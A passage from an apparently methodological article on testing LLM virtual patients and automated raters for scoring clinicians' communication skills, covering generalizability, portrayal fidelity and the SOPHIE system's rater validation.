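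Kishore chose the variances behind these numbers, so the numbers illustrate the method and can't serve as estimates for any real model. They also concern one piece of writing per person. Even the 0.94 for the tutorial's best design describes how dependably the models judge a given response, and a learner's next response could be much better or worse. A G study of an automated communication score therefore has to include cases as well as models and prompts. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) moves in this direction by analyzing tasks, scoring domains, and human and automated raters together for a Chinese language examination.

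A single automated rater causes another problem when it scores every case. In an OSCE with a different examiner at each station, one examiner's dislike of a learner's style affects one score out of ten. If the same model scores all ten conversations, its reaction to that style affects every one. With the split above, ten cases scored once each by the same model have a true coefficient of

0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.10 + 0.04 + 0.02 + 0.01) = 0.54,

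compared with 0.71 for ten different raters. Worse, a G study that used only this model would not detect the problem. The model's consistent opinion of a learner looks exactly like a lasting difference in skill, so the study would estimate learner variance at 0.30 and report a coefficient of 0.81.

Kishore built a bias of this kind into the simulated scores by making the models favor longer answers more than the human raters did. The bias made responses look more different from one another than they were, but it did not show up in the agreement between runs, the generalizability coefficient or the 0.88 correlation with human ratings. It showed up only when Kishore compared the gap between model and human scores with the length of each answer. The equivalent check for a communication score is to have several people score a sample of the same learners' conversations across different cases and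 see whether the model consistently rates particular learners higher or lower than those people do.

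## Checking that the virtual patient sets every learner the same task

The calculations for cases and raters treat a case as one fixed task, but a case is a script, and each learner sees only one performance of it. If one learner's patient weeps at the diagnosis and the next learner's patient takes it calmly, the two learners have taken different tests of empathy. Someone has to check the patient directly to detect this. Agreement between raters can't reveal it, because they all score the same performance. A generalizability study doesn't isolate it either, because the variation ends up in the learner-by-case component or the residual, where it looks like inconsistency in the learner.

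### How closely actors keep to the script

For the McGill University doctoral thesis *The Use of Standardized Patients in the Measurement of Clinical Competence*, Tamblyn (1989) had reviewers check 839 examination encounters at two medical schools against lists of each case's essential features. Only 13 of the 89 actors reproduced their case accurately. Students tended to score higher when the actor was less accurate, so the errors did more than add random noise to the scores. One possible reason is that an actor who mentions a symptom unprompted saves the student from having to ask about it.

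*Accuracy of portrayal by standardized patients* (Baig, Beran and colleagues, 2014) summarizes later papers by Tamblyn's group, which reported higher accuracy. Actors were right 93.4% of the time overall and 79.4% on physical examination findings. The two results are compatible if the thesis applied a strict standard, since an actor who gets one feature in fifteen wrong is 93% accurate but has still changed the case. Accuracy was lowest at the start of the day, improved by the fourth to sixth encounter, and fell again after the seventh to tenth.

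Baig's team filmed 16 trained actors at four stations of an examination that selects international medical graduates for residency in Alberta. Several actors played each case, and physicians checked six encounters per actor. What the actors said was mostly consistent, but their facial expressions differed significantly. At a station about a woman worried by her father's memory loss, every actor cried during a silence in all six encounters, as the script required, but one of the four never had a fitting expression while answering questions about the father's memory. At an emergency station, one actor volunteered details of her main complaint in all six encounters, and none of the others did.

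The study's overall accuracy percentages are best ignored because they count unrequested information as correct portrayal. This is partly why the actor who volunteered her complaint has the highest total at her station. Poor camera angles also made some expressions hard to judge. Still, the results suggest that actors portray facts more consistently than feelings, which is a problem for a test of communication.

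### How virtual patients depart from the case

Software doesn't tire, but it has other faults. In *Virtual Patients Using Large Language Models*, Cook, Overgaard and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models, GPT-4.0-Turbo and the older GPT-3.5-Turbo, play patients with a chronic cough or diabetes. Physicians on the team played the clinician in 48 conversations, sometimes imitating a weak student, and software played both parts in another 12. Three physicians then judged all 60 conversations. The patient was overly agreeable in 31% of their 180 judgments, was too easily convinced by the clinician in 19%, was not put off by poor performance, such as the use of jargon, in 18%, and volunteered too much information in 16%.

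All four faults make the conversation easier, and some probably help weak learners most. When a learner explains a scan in jargon, the patient should be confused, so that the learner has to try again. If the patient thanks the learner instead, the transcript doesn't show that the explanation failed, and a rater may mark it as clear. A patient who accepts the first proposal also leaves the learner no disagreement to explore. Learners then get more similar scores, which makes the scores less reliable.

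In 59% of judgments, the physicians noted that the virtual patient had expressed a preference, made a clear choice or challenged a recommendation. They recognized a patient's strong worry about cost in 47 of 48 judgments, but a milder wish to avoid tests and new drugs in only 20 of 48. Cook and colleagues point out that real patients also keep some preferences to themselves until a skilled clinician asks.

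The ratings of authenticity and user experience were poorly reproducible, with intraclass correlations of 0.17 to 0.40. Differences in severity between the three physicians accounted for 5% or less of the variation on almost every item, while differences between repeat conversations under the same conditions accounted for at least 60%. Cook and colleagues attribute the poor reproducibility largely to the model, and the physicians who held the conversations noticed that the "same" patient behaved differently the second time. But the design doesn't establish that the model was the main cause, because the variation between repeat conversations also includes each physician's inconsistency as a rater, as the team acknowledges, and the physicians would not have asked exactly the same questions twice.

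Both models are now old, and a more recent system did much better. In *Evaluating Scaffolding-Oriented Multi-Agent Large Language Model System for Clinical Interview Training* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), three clinical experts checked 2,350 messages that virtual patients with abdominal complaints sent to medical students. They found clear fidelity problems in 16 messages (about 0.68%), which could have affected at most 8% of the 207 conversations. They judged that the patient revealed information at an appropriate pace in 99.3% of messages.

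Kappa was only 0.31 for the pace of disclosure and about zero for keeping to the script, which is unsurprising when nearly every message passes. But the team settled disagreements by majority vote, so a fault that only one of the three experts noticed did not count, and the true fault rate could be higher.

A language model also has to answer questions that the case writer did not anticipate. If a learner asks whether the patient lives alone and the case doesn't specify, the model may invent an answer, and a different one for the next learner. Human actors can follow rules for such gaps. *Automated Evaluation of Standardized Patients with LLMs* (Emerson, Ha and colleagues, 2025) analyzed student interviews in which actors had to deny any symptom missing from the script and had stock answers for routine questions. Developers can constrain software in similar ways. In the original SOPHIE system,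 a rule-based program tracked the state of the conversation and suggested replies to the language model, which answered unaided only when the learner left the expected topics. Gin and colleagues gave each virtual patient a searchable database built from its case.

Some variation is deliberate. The simulated patient that Schmidgall and colleagues built for psychiatric interviews starts with one of seven moods and one of six ways of handling the truth, such as withholding or exaggerating, both chosen at random. The program updates both after each turn according to how the clinician behaves. Random starts are useful in training because no single routine works every time. In an examination, two learners would have a 1 in 42 chance of starting with the same combination, so examiners would have to start everyone with the same one.

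### Labeling each reply

Emerson and colleagues measure such departures by sorting every patient reply into one of five categories, which apply equally to actors and software. The examples in the table come from their actors.

| Label | Example | Likely effect on the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Asked how long she has had trouble breathing and whether it has worsened, the patient gives the right duration and reports no change | None |
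| Too much information | Asked only whether she feels impending doom, she adds that her chest pounds | May get credit for a finding without asking about it |
| Too little information | Asked about headaches, she mentions stress headaches but not the feeling of a band around her head | Misses a finding despite asking |
| Incorrect | She reports heavy bleeding throughout her period, but the case limits it to the first three days | May reason from a false fact |
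| Not applicable | She thanks a student who has promised to support her | Does not count toward factual accuracy |

Two experts labeled 2,248 replies from 41 conversations. They agreed on 76.5% of the 1,104 replies that both labeled independently (kappa 0.50). Many disagreements were about whether a reply was correct or slightly too generous. Not counting "not applicable" replies, one expert judged 91% of the actors' replies correct and the other 94%, close to the figure from Tamblyn's group.

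Emerson and colleagues then had OpenAI's GPT-4o label the same replies, using the actors' instructions and the conversation so far. It recognized correct replies fairly well, but only 9% of the 278 replies it labeled "too much information" had that label from the experts. In another version, the model first wrote the reply that the patient should have given and then compared it with the actual one. This caught 81% of the replies that gave too much information, but it flagged 555 replies, a quarter of the total, and only 11% of those flags were right. The second version is too inaccurate to judge replies on its own, but a person could read only the flagged replies and still find most of these particular errors. A newer model might do better, although this is hard to test because the experts disagreed with each other.

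Under this scheme, a virtual patient could give only correct answers and never show fear or sadness, which matters for communication scores. Thanks for a promise of support, for example, are labelled "not applicable", a category that covered 21% of one expert's labels and 32% of the other's. Checking a test of empathy therefore also requires counting how often the patient expresses an emotion that the learner could respond to.

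### Openings for empathy

A learner can't respond to distress that the patient never shows. Suppose a learner would score 4 out of 5 for both empathetic language and validating emotions when the patient is visibly afraid. If the patient stays cheerful, a rater who applies the 3E rubric literally might give 1 for each. On the scales listed in the SOPHIE preprint, the learner would then lose 6 of the 30 Empathize points, or 0.20, because the patient behaved differently.

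Haut and colleagues designed SOPHIE so that learners would notice the patient's distress. She becomes more distressed when the learner fails to address her emotions, and she ends the conversation after three failures. The designers preferred clear expressions to natural ones and describe the changes in expressiveness as a way to cue the learner.

Making the patient's distress more obvious when a learner misses it is sensible in teaching, but in a test it gives more help to learners who miss the signs. One learner may respond to the first quiet hint of fear, while another ignores two hints and responds only to open anguish. Raters who mark only whether the learner validated the patient's emotions could credit both equally. Rating the reply to each opening, as the Empathic Communication Coding System does, would show that the second learner missed two out of three. The escalation could not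 directly distort the SOPHIE trial's scores, which came from conversations with human actors, but it would matter wherever learners are scored on conversations with such a virtual patient.

Gin and colleagues drop items for skills that the learner had no chance to show, which avoids penalizing a learner whose patient never became upset. But their model assumes that the probability of having that chance depends only on the case and the competency being rated. In a real conversation it also depends on the learner, since patients confide more in someone who invites them to. A learner who lectures for ten minutes may hear no worries, and if the empathy items are then dropped, the score will not reflect a failure that the test is meant to detect.

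A safer design fixes in advance the minimum that every learner will hear. The patient could express fear once after hearing the diagnosis and once near the end, in roughly the same words whatever the learner does, and reveal deeper worries only if invited. In *It Talks Like a Patient, But Feels Different* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 12 medical students who took part in interviews and design workshops proposed a similar rule for clinical facts. Visible signs such as jaundice would always be present, and other information would depend on the learner's questions. The students also complained that human actors sometimes "answer too easily or become deliberately vague."

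### Whether learners feel anything for software

Openings help only if learners respond to them as they would to a person. About two thirds of SOPHIE 2.0 users reported feeling genuine empathy for the virtual patient. In the earlier SOPHIE trial, however, learners rated the virtual human's realism 3.4 out of 5, compared with 4.7 for the feedback. Some called the interactions "creepy" or "uncanny", and they objected to stilted lines in which the patient thanked them for letting her express her emotions. The physicians in Cook's study left out their questionnaire item about being fully engaged because they had not felt immersed, though holding and rating dozens of conversations may also have reduced their engagement.

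Talking to a program instead of a person could raise or lower a learner's scores. Clinicians whose kind words come from real concern may say fewer of them to a program, while those who have memorized suitable phrases can still use them, in which case the test would favor recitation. But some SOPHIE users said they experimented more because they could not hurt a real patient. Students in Gao and colleagues' study cared more about whether the simulation suited what they were practicing than about how natural the dialogue sounded, but they were imagining an ideal system rather than testing one.

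In a study by Yang and colleagues, students who had practiced with a virtual patient and an automated tutor were 31 percentage points more likely to express empathy in the final examination than students who had worked through structured case materials. The examination patient was also software, and the researchers caution that the result doesn't establish whether a real patient would feel heard.

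### Testing the system with simulated learners

Gin and colleagues argue that real students should not be the first to discover a system's faults, because a subtly wrong portrayal or misleading feedback can affect what beginners learn. They therefore ran their whole system without people. They created 40 simulated first-year medical students by instructing a language model to show different levels of six competencies, including patient care, medical knowledge, professionalism, and interpersonal and communication skills. Each simulated student talked with four virtual patients, who had back pain, an unexplained fever, meningitis and metastatic colon cancer. Four automated raters scored each of the 160 conversations, rating each item from 1 to 5.

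The statistical model has two steps. The first estimates how good the performance on an item really was, on the same five-level scale:

P(performance at level k or below) = σ(b_k − s)

Here s is the learner's ability plus the easiness of the case, weighted by the competencies that the item measures. The threshold b_k marks the top of level k, and σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The second step describes how a rater turns the performance into a mark:

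P(mark of k or below) = σ(c_k − d × (performance level − 1) ÷ 4)

Higher thresholds c_k mean a stricter rater. The parameter d is the rater's sensitivity, or ability to tell good performances from poor ones. The basic Rasch model allows raters to differ in strictness but not in sensitivity.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rater has a sensitivity of 8 and thresholds of 1, 3, 5 and 7. The probability that the rater gives a mark of 4 or 5 is 1 − σ(5 − 6), or 73%, for a level 4 performance and 5% for a level 2 performance. Raising every threshold by one lowers these probabilities to 50% and 2%, so the rater is harsher on both performances. Halving the sensitivity and the original thresholds instead gives 62% and 18%, so the rater distinguishes the two performances less well.

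Gin and colleagues knew each simulated learner's true level, so they could check whether the model recovered it. The correlation between true and estimated levels ranged from 0.76 for patient care to 0.38 for practice-based learning and improvement. With only 40 learners, the 95% confidence interval for the lower figure runs from about 0.08 to 0.62. The researchers had set the competencies independently, but the estimates for communication and professionalism correlated at 0.54, which suggests that the system could not fully separate the two.

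Consistency across cases was just as uneven. Estimates of professionalism from different cases correlated at 0.65 on average, and those for communication were also fairly consistent. The average correlation for medical knowledge was 0.03, so a learner's result on one case gave almost no information about their result on the next. The cancer conversation was the easiest of the four cases overall, and meningitis was the hardest. The four raters behaved similarly, but this is not evidence that they were right, because they used the same model and instructions with different random seeds.

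Gin and colleagues therefore propose releasing such systems in stages. Tests without people come first, followed by trials with human experts, then advanced learners, then broader groups of learners. Each stage must produce its own evidence before the next begins. In the expert stage, the team would check whether the patients are clinically plausible, whether human and automated raters agree, and whether the estimates stay consistent across cases. Gin and colleagues consider their system ready for this stage, despite the weak results for some competencies.

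If the automated raters can't distinguish simulated learners built to differ, they will probably do no better with real students. If they can, that is weaker evidence that the system works, because one language model is recognizing behavior that another produced. The simulated learners acted out written descriptions of competence, and the raters looked for similar things. Real students can be kind in ways that no description lists, and they can freeze, misread the patient, find the avatar creepy, or work out which phrases earn points. Gin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown whether their simulated learners reason like real ones, or whether the automated raters judge as experts would.

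People can play learners of known ability too. *Performance of standardized examinees in a standardized patient examination* reports on people trained to perform as strong or weak candidates. After corrections from a video review, the strong ones averaged 77.3% and the weak ones 44.0%, and they followed their training about 97% of the time. The review found 47 discrepancies between the training and the scores, most of them in communication skills. Trained examinees are still acting, but they give a school a check that doesn't rely on a language model to play the learner or to judge the learner's true ability.

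### Replacing the software with human patients

The most direct test of a virtual patient is to run the same scenarios with people playing the patient. Schmidgall and colleagues did this with psychiatrists in their test of AI clinicians, which compared a base model from Google with a version trained on simulated interviews. The table gives rank correlations across the 60 scenarios, where 1 means that both methods put the scenarios in the same order.

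| What the comparison changes | Base model | Trained model | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrist or automated rater, same conversations with human patients | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Human or simulated patient, same automated rater | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Both patient and rater | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

The simulated patients made the task easier. The trained model's interviews took a median of 16 turns with them, compared with 60 with the psychiatrists. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trained model scored 0.23 higher with the simulated patients and the base model scored 0.10 higher, so the measured gain from training grew by about 60%, from 0.21 to 0.34. A school could not correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from every score, because the simulated patients raised the two models' scores by different amounts.

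The automated rater also exaggerated the difference between the models. On the same conversations with human patients, it preferred the trained model in 55 of the 60 pairs, while the psychiatrists preferred it in 46. The rater and the psychiatrists agreed on individual pairs no better than chance (kappa −0.14), though both judged the trained model better overall and in every clinical category.

The correlations show whether the same scenarios were hard for one clinician under both conditions, but a school needs to know whether the same human learners do well under both. The figure of 0.68 therefore doesn't estimate how well a virtual patient would rank students. The correlations could also have been lower because the human and simulated patients used different interfaces and only one psychiatrist scored each conversation.

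One result may carry over to students, though. The trained model had practiced on the same kind of simulated patient, with rewards from the same family of automated rater, and it gained more than the base model from being tested on such a patient. It also outscored the base model when psychiatrists served as patients and raters, so its improvement was real, but the simulated test overstated it. Students who practice for weeks with a virtual patient could likewise learn what that patient responds to.

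### A fidelity check

A school can run a useful check in a few days. For each case, the case writer lists what the patient must reveal unprompted, what it should reveal only if asked, what it should resist, and when and how strongly it should show emotion. Staff then write three fixed scripts of questions and remarks, one skilled, one average, and one that ignores distress and uses jargon. They run each script 20 times against the virtual patient, without a human learner. Cook and colleagues paid about 50 cents per conversation, and at that rate 60 runs of each of eight cases would cost about $245.

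Two people label the replies with the Emerson categories and mark every emotional opening. If 60 runs contain no serious errors, such as a wrong diagnosis or a missing expression of fear, the school can be 95% confident that the true rate of such errors is below 5%. With 20 clean runs, it could only be confident that the rate is below 14%. The two people can also label some recorded encounters with actors in the same way, which gives a fair standard because the software needs to be at least as consistent as the actors it replaces.

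The fixed scripts also show how much the score varies because of the patient alone. If the scores for 20 runs of the average script have a standard deviation of 0.05, and scoring one of those transcripts 20 times gives a standard deviation of 0.02, the patient accounts for a standard deviation of √(0.05² − 0.02²), or about 0.046. In the SOPHIE trial, participants' scores before training had standard deviations of 0.09 and 0.13, so variation of this size would be a serious problem in a test based on one conversation. The skilled script should also score well above the poor one. If it doesn't, the patient may be too forgiving or the rater may miss differences in skill, and reading the transcripts will usually show which.

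During an examination, the system should record how many openings and how many unrequested facts the patient gave each learner. When a learner fails after receiving few openings, a person should read the transcript and decide whether the patient withheld them or the learner cut them off. The school also needs to repeat the scripted runs whenever the case, the instructions or the underlying model changes, including when the supplier updates the model.

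## Building an automated rater and testing it: the SOPHIE system

Even when a virtual patient gives every learner the same openings, a person or a program still has to score the conversation. The SOPHIE project at the University of Rochester is a good case to follow because its researchers have published each stage since 2020, including measures they later dropped.

### Counting words and turns

Ali, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Novel Computational Linguistic Measures, Dialogue System and the Development of SOPHIE*, began by analyzing transcripts of 382 visits between patients with late-stage cancer and 38 oncologists. Each doctor had estimated the patient's chance of living two more years, on a seven-step scale from 100% to 0%, and each patient had guessed the doctor's estimate. If the two answers were more than one step apart, the researchers counted the prognosis as misunderstood. They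 looked for patterns in the doctors' speech that were associated with misunderstanding.

One pattern was lecturing, which the program detects by moving a window of 20 turns along the transcript and counting each window in which the doctor speaks at least 103 words and the patient at most 103. In the half of the visits with higher lecturing scores, 83.6% of patients misunderstood their prognosis, compared with 72.3% in the other half. Ali and colleagues chose the values 20 and 103 because they spread the visits' scores out the most. They did not test whether a person would call the flagged passages lecturing. They also warn that a doctor who notices a patient's confusion may explain at greater length, so the misunderstanding may cause the long turns. The published formula adds up windows without dividing by the number of windows, so a visit can score higher simply because it is long.

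The other pattern was the rise and fall of positive language. The doctors fell into three groups, and misunderstanding was least common (46.1%) among patients whose doctors varied their tone and ended positively. That group contained only 15 visits, and its difference from the largest group (67.9%) was statistically borderline. When eight clinicians tried the first version of SOPHIE, seven did not understand what the positive-language values meant and often confused them with empathy.

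By the time of Haut and colleagues' 2023 pilot, the feedback page also covered clarity. It showed the clinician's speaking rate in words per minute, Flesch–Kincaid reading level, and percentage of words that appeared on a list of hedges (words that soften a statement). The system also used text patterns to identify questions and classify them as open or closed. These measures are simple to compute, repeatable and easy to act on, but they don't account for context. For example, in the later trial's Be Explicit module, clinicians were asked to convey the uncertainty of a prognosis, which is hard to do without hedging.

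For the trial, the team dropped the pronoun and positive-language measures and added a classifier, which labels a statement as empowering, explicit or empathetic if either hand-written rules or a small trained language model detects the skill. In a sample transcript in Haut and colleagues' preprint, a doctor tells the patient "you have only a few months left I am afraid", and the classifier labels the statement empathetic, probably because of the words "I am afraid". It does not label the statement explicit, although this is the clearest example of explicit communication in the excerpt.

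### A rater that fills in the same form as people

In both the pilot and the trial, people assigned the scores using a rating form, not any of these measures. By the time of the trial, that form was the 18-item 3E rubric. Hasan and colleagues wanted learners to be able to practice whenever they liked, and they say they automated the scoring because human rating takes effort.

A language model suits the task better than counting does because many items depend on meaning. A program can count a clinician's questions, but it has to interpret them to tell whether the clinician asked permission to discuss the prognosis. A language model can also answer the same 18 items as the human raters, so researchers can compare the two sets of scores directly.

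Hasan and colleagues automatically transcribed the trial's 102 recorded conversations. They then gave each candidate model a single prompt containing the transcript, the rubric, the human raters' instructions and directions for reporting the scores. The model rated every item, and the team combined the ratings with the formula from the trial. They compared the results with the average of the human ratings, using the Pearson correlation and the mean absolute error.

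They tested ten settings. They ran four OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and a "mini" version of each) at both low and high reasoning effort, and also tested GPT-4.1 and its mini version, which have no reasoning effort option. The table shows the four settings with the highest overall correlations and the one with the lowest.

| Setting | Empower (r) | Be Explicit (r) | Empathize (r) | Overall (r) | Overall mean error |
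|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.774 | 0.108 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.773 | 0.129 |
| GPT-5-mini, high reasoning | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.761 | 0.154 |
| GPT-5.4, low reasoning (chosen) | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.759 | 0.106 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, low reasoning | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.641 | 0.140 |

Hasan and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 with low reasoning for its combined performance across the skills and its low error. It had the smallest overall error of the ten settings, but GPT-4.1's error was only 0.002 higher and its overall correlation was slightly better. The choice mattered much more for the Be Explicit skill, on which the chosen setting ranked ninth.

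The researchers say they do not know why agreement was weak on Be Explicit. Participants' scores varied less on this skill than on the other two, which probably contributed, since less variation lowers any correlation. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 reached an agreement of 0.60 with the same human ratings. The item on medical jargon may also be worth checking. It is worded negatively, so analysts have to reverse its rating before adding it to the total. Failing to do so for the model's ratings would reduce agreement on this skill only.

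The choice of rater also affects the later results. Rescoring the SOPHIE 2.0 transcripts with GPT-4.1 would show whether their nearly flat Be Explicit scores depend on the rater.

### Whether the model matches a human rater

Hasan and colleagues then compared GPT-5.4's scores with those from five human sources. They counted the 13 standardized patients (SPs) as one source and each of the four third-party raters as another. They correlated each human source's scores with the average of the other four, and the model's scores with the average of all five.

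| Rater | Compared with | Pearson r | ICC, absolute agreement | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, low reasoning | All five human sources | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.106 |
| Standardized patients | Four third-party raters | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.155 |
| Third-party rater 0 | Other four sources | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.111 |
| Third-party rater 1 | Other four sources | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.145 |
| Third-party rater 2 | Other four sources | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.128 |
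| Third-party rater 3 | Other four sources | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.126 |

The model's intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.746 is within the human range of about 0.60 to 0.78, and its average error is the smallest in the table. Hasan and colleagues emphasize that the model used only transcripts, while the SPs had been in the conversation and the third-party raters had watched recordings. They conclude that the words alone contain substantial information about the three skills.

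That is a fair reading of the table, but the human raters' correlations vary widely. Two of the third-party raters agreed with their colleagues clearly better than the other two did, and the model's correlation falls between the two pairs. The result supports using the model in place of one ordinary rater, but not in place of the five-person average that the trial relied on.

The comparison also gives the model a small advantage, because an average of five sources contains less random error than an average of four. If the raters were interchangeable, the fifth source would raise a correlation by only about 0.01. The team also compared the model with the four third-party raters alone, which allows an equal comparison with the SPs. The model then had a correlation of 0.72 and an ICC of 0.70, slightly better than the SPs' 0.68 and 0.63. With 102 conversations, differences of this size could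 be due to chance.

#### Choosing and testing on the same conversations

The team picked the best of ten settings using the same 102 conversations on which they then reported its accuracy, so some of its advantage could be due to chance and not recur with new conversations. The inflation is probably small for the overall correlation, because the chosen setting ranked fourth on that measure. It matters more for the mean error, on which the setting ranked first by 0.002.

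#### Two conversations per participant

The 102 conversations came from 51 people. If a person's two scores correlate at 0.5, 102 conversations contain roughly as much information as 68 from different people, so a confidence interval that ignores the pairing is too narrow.

The human scores rose from about 0.55 before training or reading to 0.66 afterward, and by the published means and standard deviations that rise accounts for about 18% of the variation in overall scores. A rater that detected only whether a conversation was the first or the second would therefore correlate at about 0.42 (√0.18) with the human average. If the same share of the variation in the model's scores came from this rise, its correlation within a single round would be about

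(0.759 − 0.18) ÷ (1 − 0.18) = 0.71.

The model would still be useful, but 0.71 is a better estimate for a class in which everyone is at the same stage of training.

#### Rescaled scores

Hasan and colleagues rescaled each human rater's scores before averaging them, which removes differences in severity. The ICC of 0.746 therefore can't show whether the model rates more harshly than people do.

This matters for interpreting the score of 0.47. Before rescaling, the human raters' average over the trial's 102 conversations was about 0.61. The model's average over the SOPHIE 2.0 conversations was about 0.44. The team could calculate the model's unscaled average for the original 102 conversations from data it already has. Publishing that average would show how much of the gap, if any, comes from the model scoring more harshly than the human raters.

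#### Words without sound or pictures

The model had no direct evidence for the item on silence, which is worth up to 5 of the 30 Empathize points. The timestamped transcripts the team offers other researchers could show the pauses between turns, but Hasan and colleagues say the rater works without vocal, visual or emotional cues. The first Empower item, on drawing out the patient's main concerns within five minutes, also depends on timing.

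The model has to rate silence even without information about pauses, and it may infer a rating from the rest of the conversation. Publishing the agreement between the model and human raters for each item would help test this. If they agreed closely on silence, the model's rating would reflect a general impression of the clinician, and perhaps the human ratings would too.

#### From three cancer cases to 24 scenarios

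The 102 conversations used three advanced cancer cases, with people playing the patients. SOPHIE 2.0 applies the rater to conversations with software-played patients in 24 scenarios, but the published evaluation includes no human ratings of those conversations. Half of the scenarios come from teaching materials for standardized patients, and clinical experts wrote the other half for the platform.

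The transcripts probably differ in form as well as subject. In 2020, Ali and colleagues cited research showing that people take shorter turns when they talk to software, and warned that this could affect a lecturing measure developed on conversations between people. In *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared replies from ten language models with those of human actors playing patients with respiratory problems. No model was consistently the most humanlike across meaning, conversational style, language and emotion. This rater learned nothing from the 102 conversations, so it may handle such differences better than one trained on them, but only human ratings of the new transcripts can confirm this.

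Each participant talked to one patient that ran on GPT-4o-mini and one that ran on HAL, the team's own model, built on the open Qwen2.5 model. The average scores were 0.437 and 0.438, so there is no sign that the rater, an OpenAI model, favored conversations with another OpenAI model. The confidence interval for the difference, −0.034 to 0.036, is narrow enough to exclude a large effect but is about half the size of the average gain between conversations.

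### Correcting for an imperfect reference

The human average is itself an imperfect measure, and its random errors lower the correlation with any other rater. The standard correction from classical test theory divides the observed correlation by the square root of the reference's reliability:

corrected r = observed r ÷ √(reliability of the reference)

Dividing 0.759 by the square root of the trial's reliability (0.88) gives 0.81, which estimates how strongly the model's scores would correlate with the average of an unlimited number of similar raters.

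The 0.88, however, describes only the four third-party raters, while the 0.759 comes from a comparison that also includes the SPs. The correlation with the third-party raters alone is 0.719, which becomes 0.77 when corrected. Both corrections treat 0.88 as the reliability of the four raters' average. If 0.88 is instead the reliability of a single rater, the average has almost no random error, and the corrected correlation is only about 0.73.

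The correction is larger when the reference is weaker. It raises a correlation from 0.262 to 0.355 in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), which predicts how safe streets look to people.

A corrected correlation is easy to misuse because an uncorrected human figure makes a poor comparison. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), a study of software that scores the speech of language learners, separates the ceiling that the reference's reliability sets for any rater from the correlation to expect from one ordinary person:

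expected r for one person = √(reliability of one rater × reliability of the reference)

For one third-party rater in the SOPHIE trial, this gives √(0.65 × 0.88) = 0.76. The model's uncorrected 0.72 is close to 0.76 and far below the ceiling of 0.94.

The proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) expresses the same idea as a share of variance. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) recommends it because it accounts for error in human scores. Calculating it requires more than one human score for at least some of the performances. If the model's scores were first adjusted to the human scale, the PRMSE would be the square of the corrected correlation, which is between 0.59 (0.77²) and 0.65 (0.81²). One human rater with a reliability of 0.65 would also explain 65% of the variance.

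No such formula removes the error from an individual learner's score. The model's average error on the rescaled scores was 0.106, larger than the average gain of 0.068 between users' two conversations. Most random errors cancel in an average over 59 people, but a single learner's rise of 0.07 could easily be noise.

The correction also assumes that raters' errors are independent and average out to zero, as *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) states. The SOPHIE raters are unlikely to meet that condition fully, because all 17 were actors who had learned the 3E framework from the same Rochester program. If that training led them all to overvalue certain phrases, the shared error would raise their reliability, and the correction would count it as part of the true score. The model's errors are also a problem. *Beyond correlation* (2024) points out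 that machines tend to make systematic errors, which agreement statistics are not designed to detect.

A panel of human raters can be reliable and still be the wrong standard for judging an automated rater. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) compared one automated rater with two groups of people who had scored the same 1,600 written summaries. Its scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts but only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. Both groups' average scores were reliable, so correcting for rater noise would not have revealed that the choice of group mattered. The SOPHIE rater's 0.76 likewise measures its agreement with actors from one communication program. Oncologists or patients with cancer might rank the same conversations differently, but the study did not use either group as raters.

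### The 59-person study

Hasan and colleagues recruited clinicians and students online between February and July 2026. Of the 91 people who completed the opening survey, 65 began a conversation and 59 finished the study. Participants chose their own AI patients, and each conversation lasted 3 to 10 minutes. GPT-5.4 scored all 118 conversations.

The rise from 0.403 to 0.471 is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval for the rise, 0.038 to 0.098). But the study had no control group, so the rise can't be attributed to practice or feedback. In the randomized trial, the control group only read about the 3E skills and still gained 0.06 between its two conversations with actors. The scales and raters differ, so the two gains are not strictly comparable, but 0.068 is no larger than a team should expect from reading and repetition.

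Hasan and colleagues use the higher scores of participants with earlier communication training (0.468 against 0.426, one-sided p = 0.013) both as evidence that the rater detects skill and as a sign that earlier training improved skill. The same difference can't establish both, because it supports the rater if training is known to work and supports the training if the rater is known to be accurate. Trained participants may also have scored higher only because they knew the phrases that earn points on the form.

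The researchers say that their sample was modest and varied and that they do not know why people dropped out. They describe the test of the rater as internal because it used archived data from the earlier trial. They call for studies with new groups of participants and for measures of retention and performance in actual clinical encounters. They also want the rater's successes and failures studied before it is deployed more widely.

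Their main argument for the system is access. Nearly three quarters of the participants had never had communication training, 86% found the platform easy to use, and 66% found talking to an AI less stressful than talking to a person. Practice available at any hour without an actor could help many such learners even if its scores were rough, as long as nobody treats the scores as more exact than they are.

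### What a better test would add

The team could make some improvements without new data. They could choose the model using the conversations of 34 of the trial's 51 participants, measure the model's accuracy on the other 17, and rotate the groups until everyone has been in the test group once. Both of a participant's conversations have to stay in the same group, or the test would include people whose speech had already influenced the choice of model. The team could address most of the other objections by reporting unscaled scores and separate results for first conversations, second conversations and each of the three cases.

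The team could also test directly whether the model can replace a rater. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) leaves out each human rater in turn and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining raters about as well as the omitted rater did. The model passes if it does so for at least half of the raters. Because the model and the omitted rater are compared with the same people, the model no longer has the advantage of being a fifth source.

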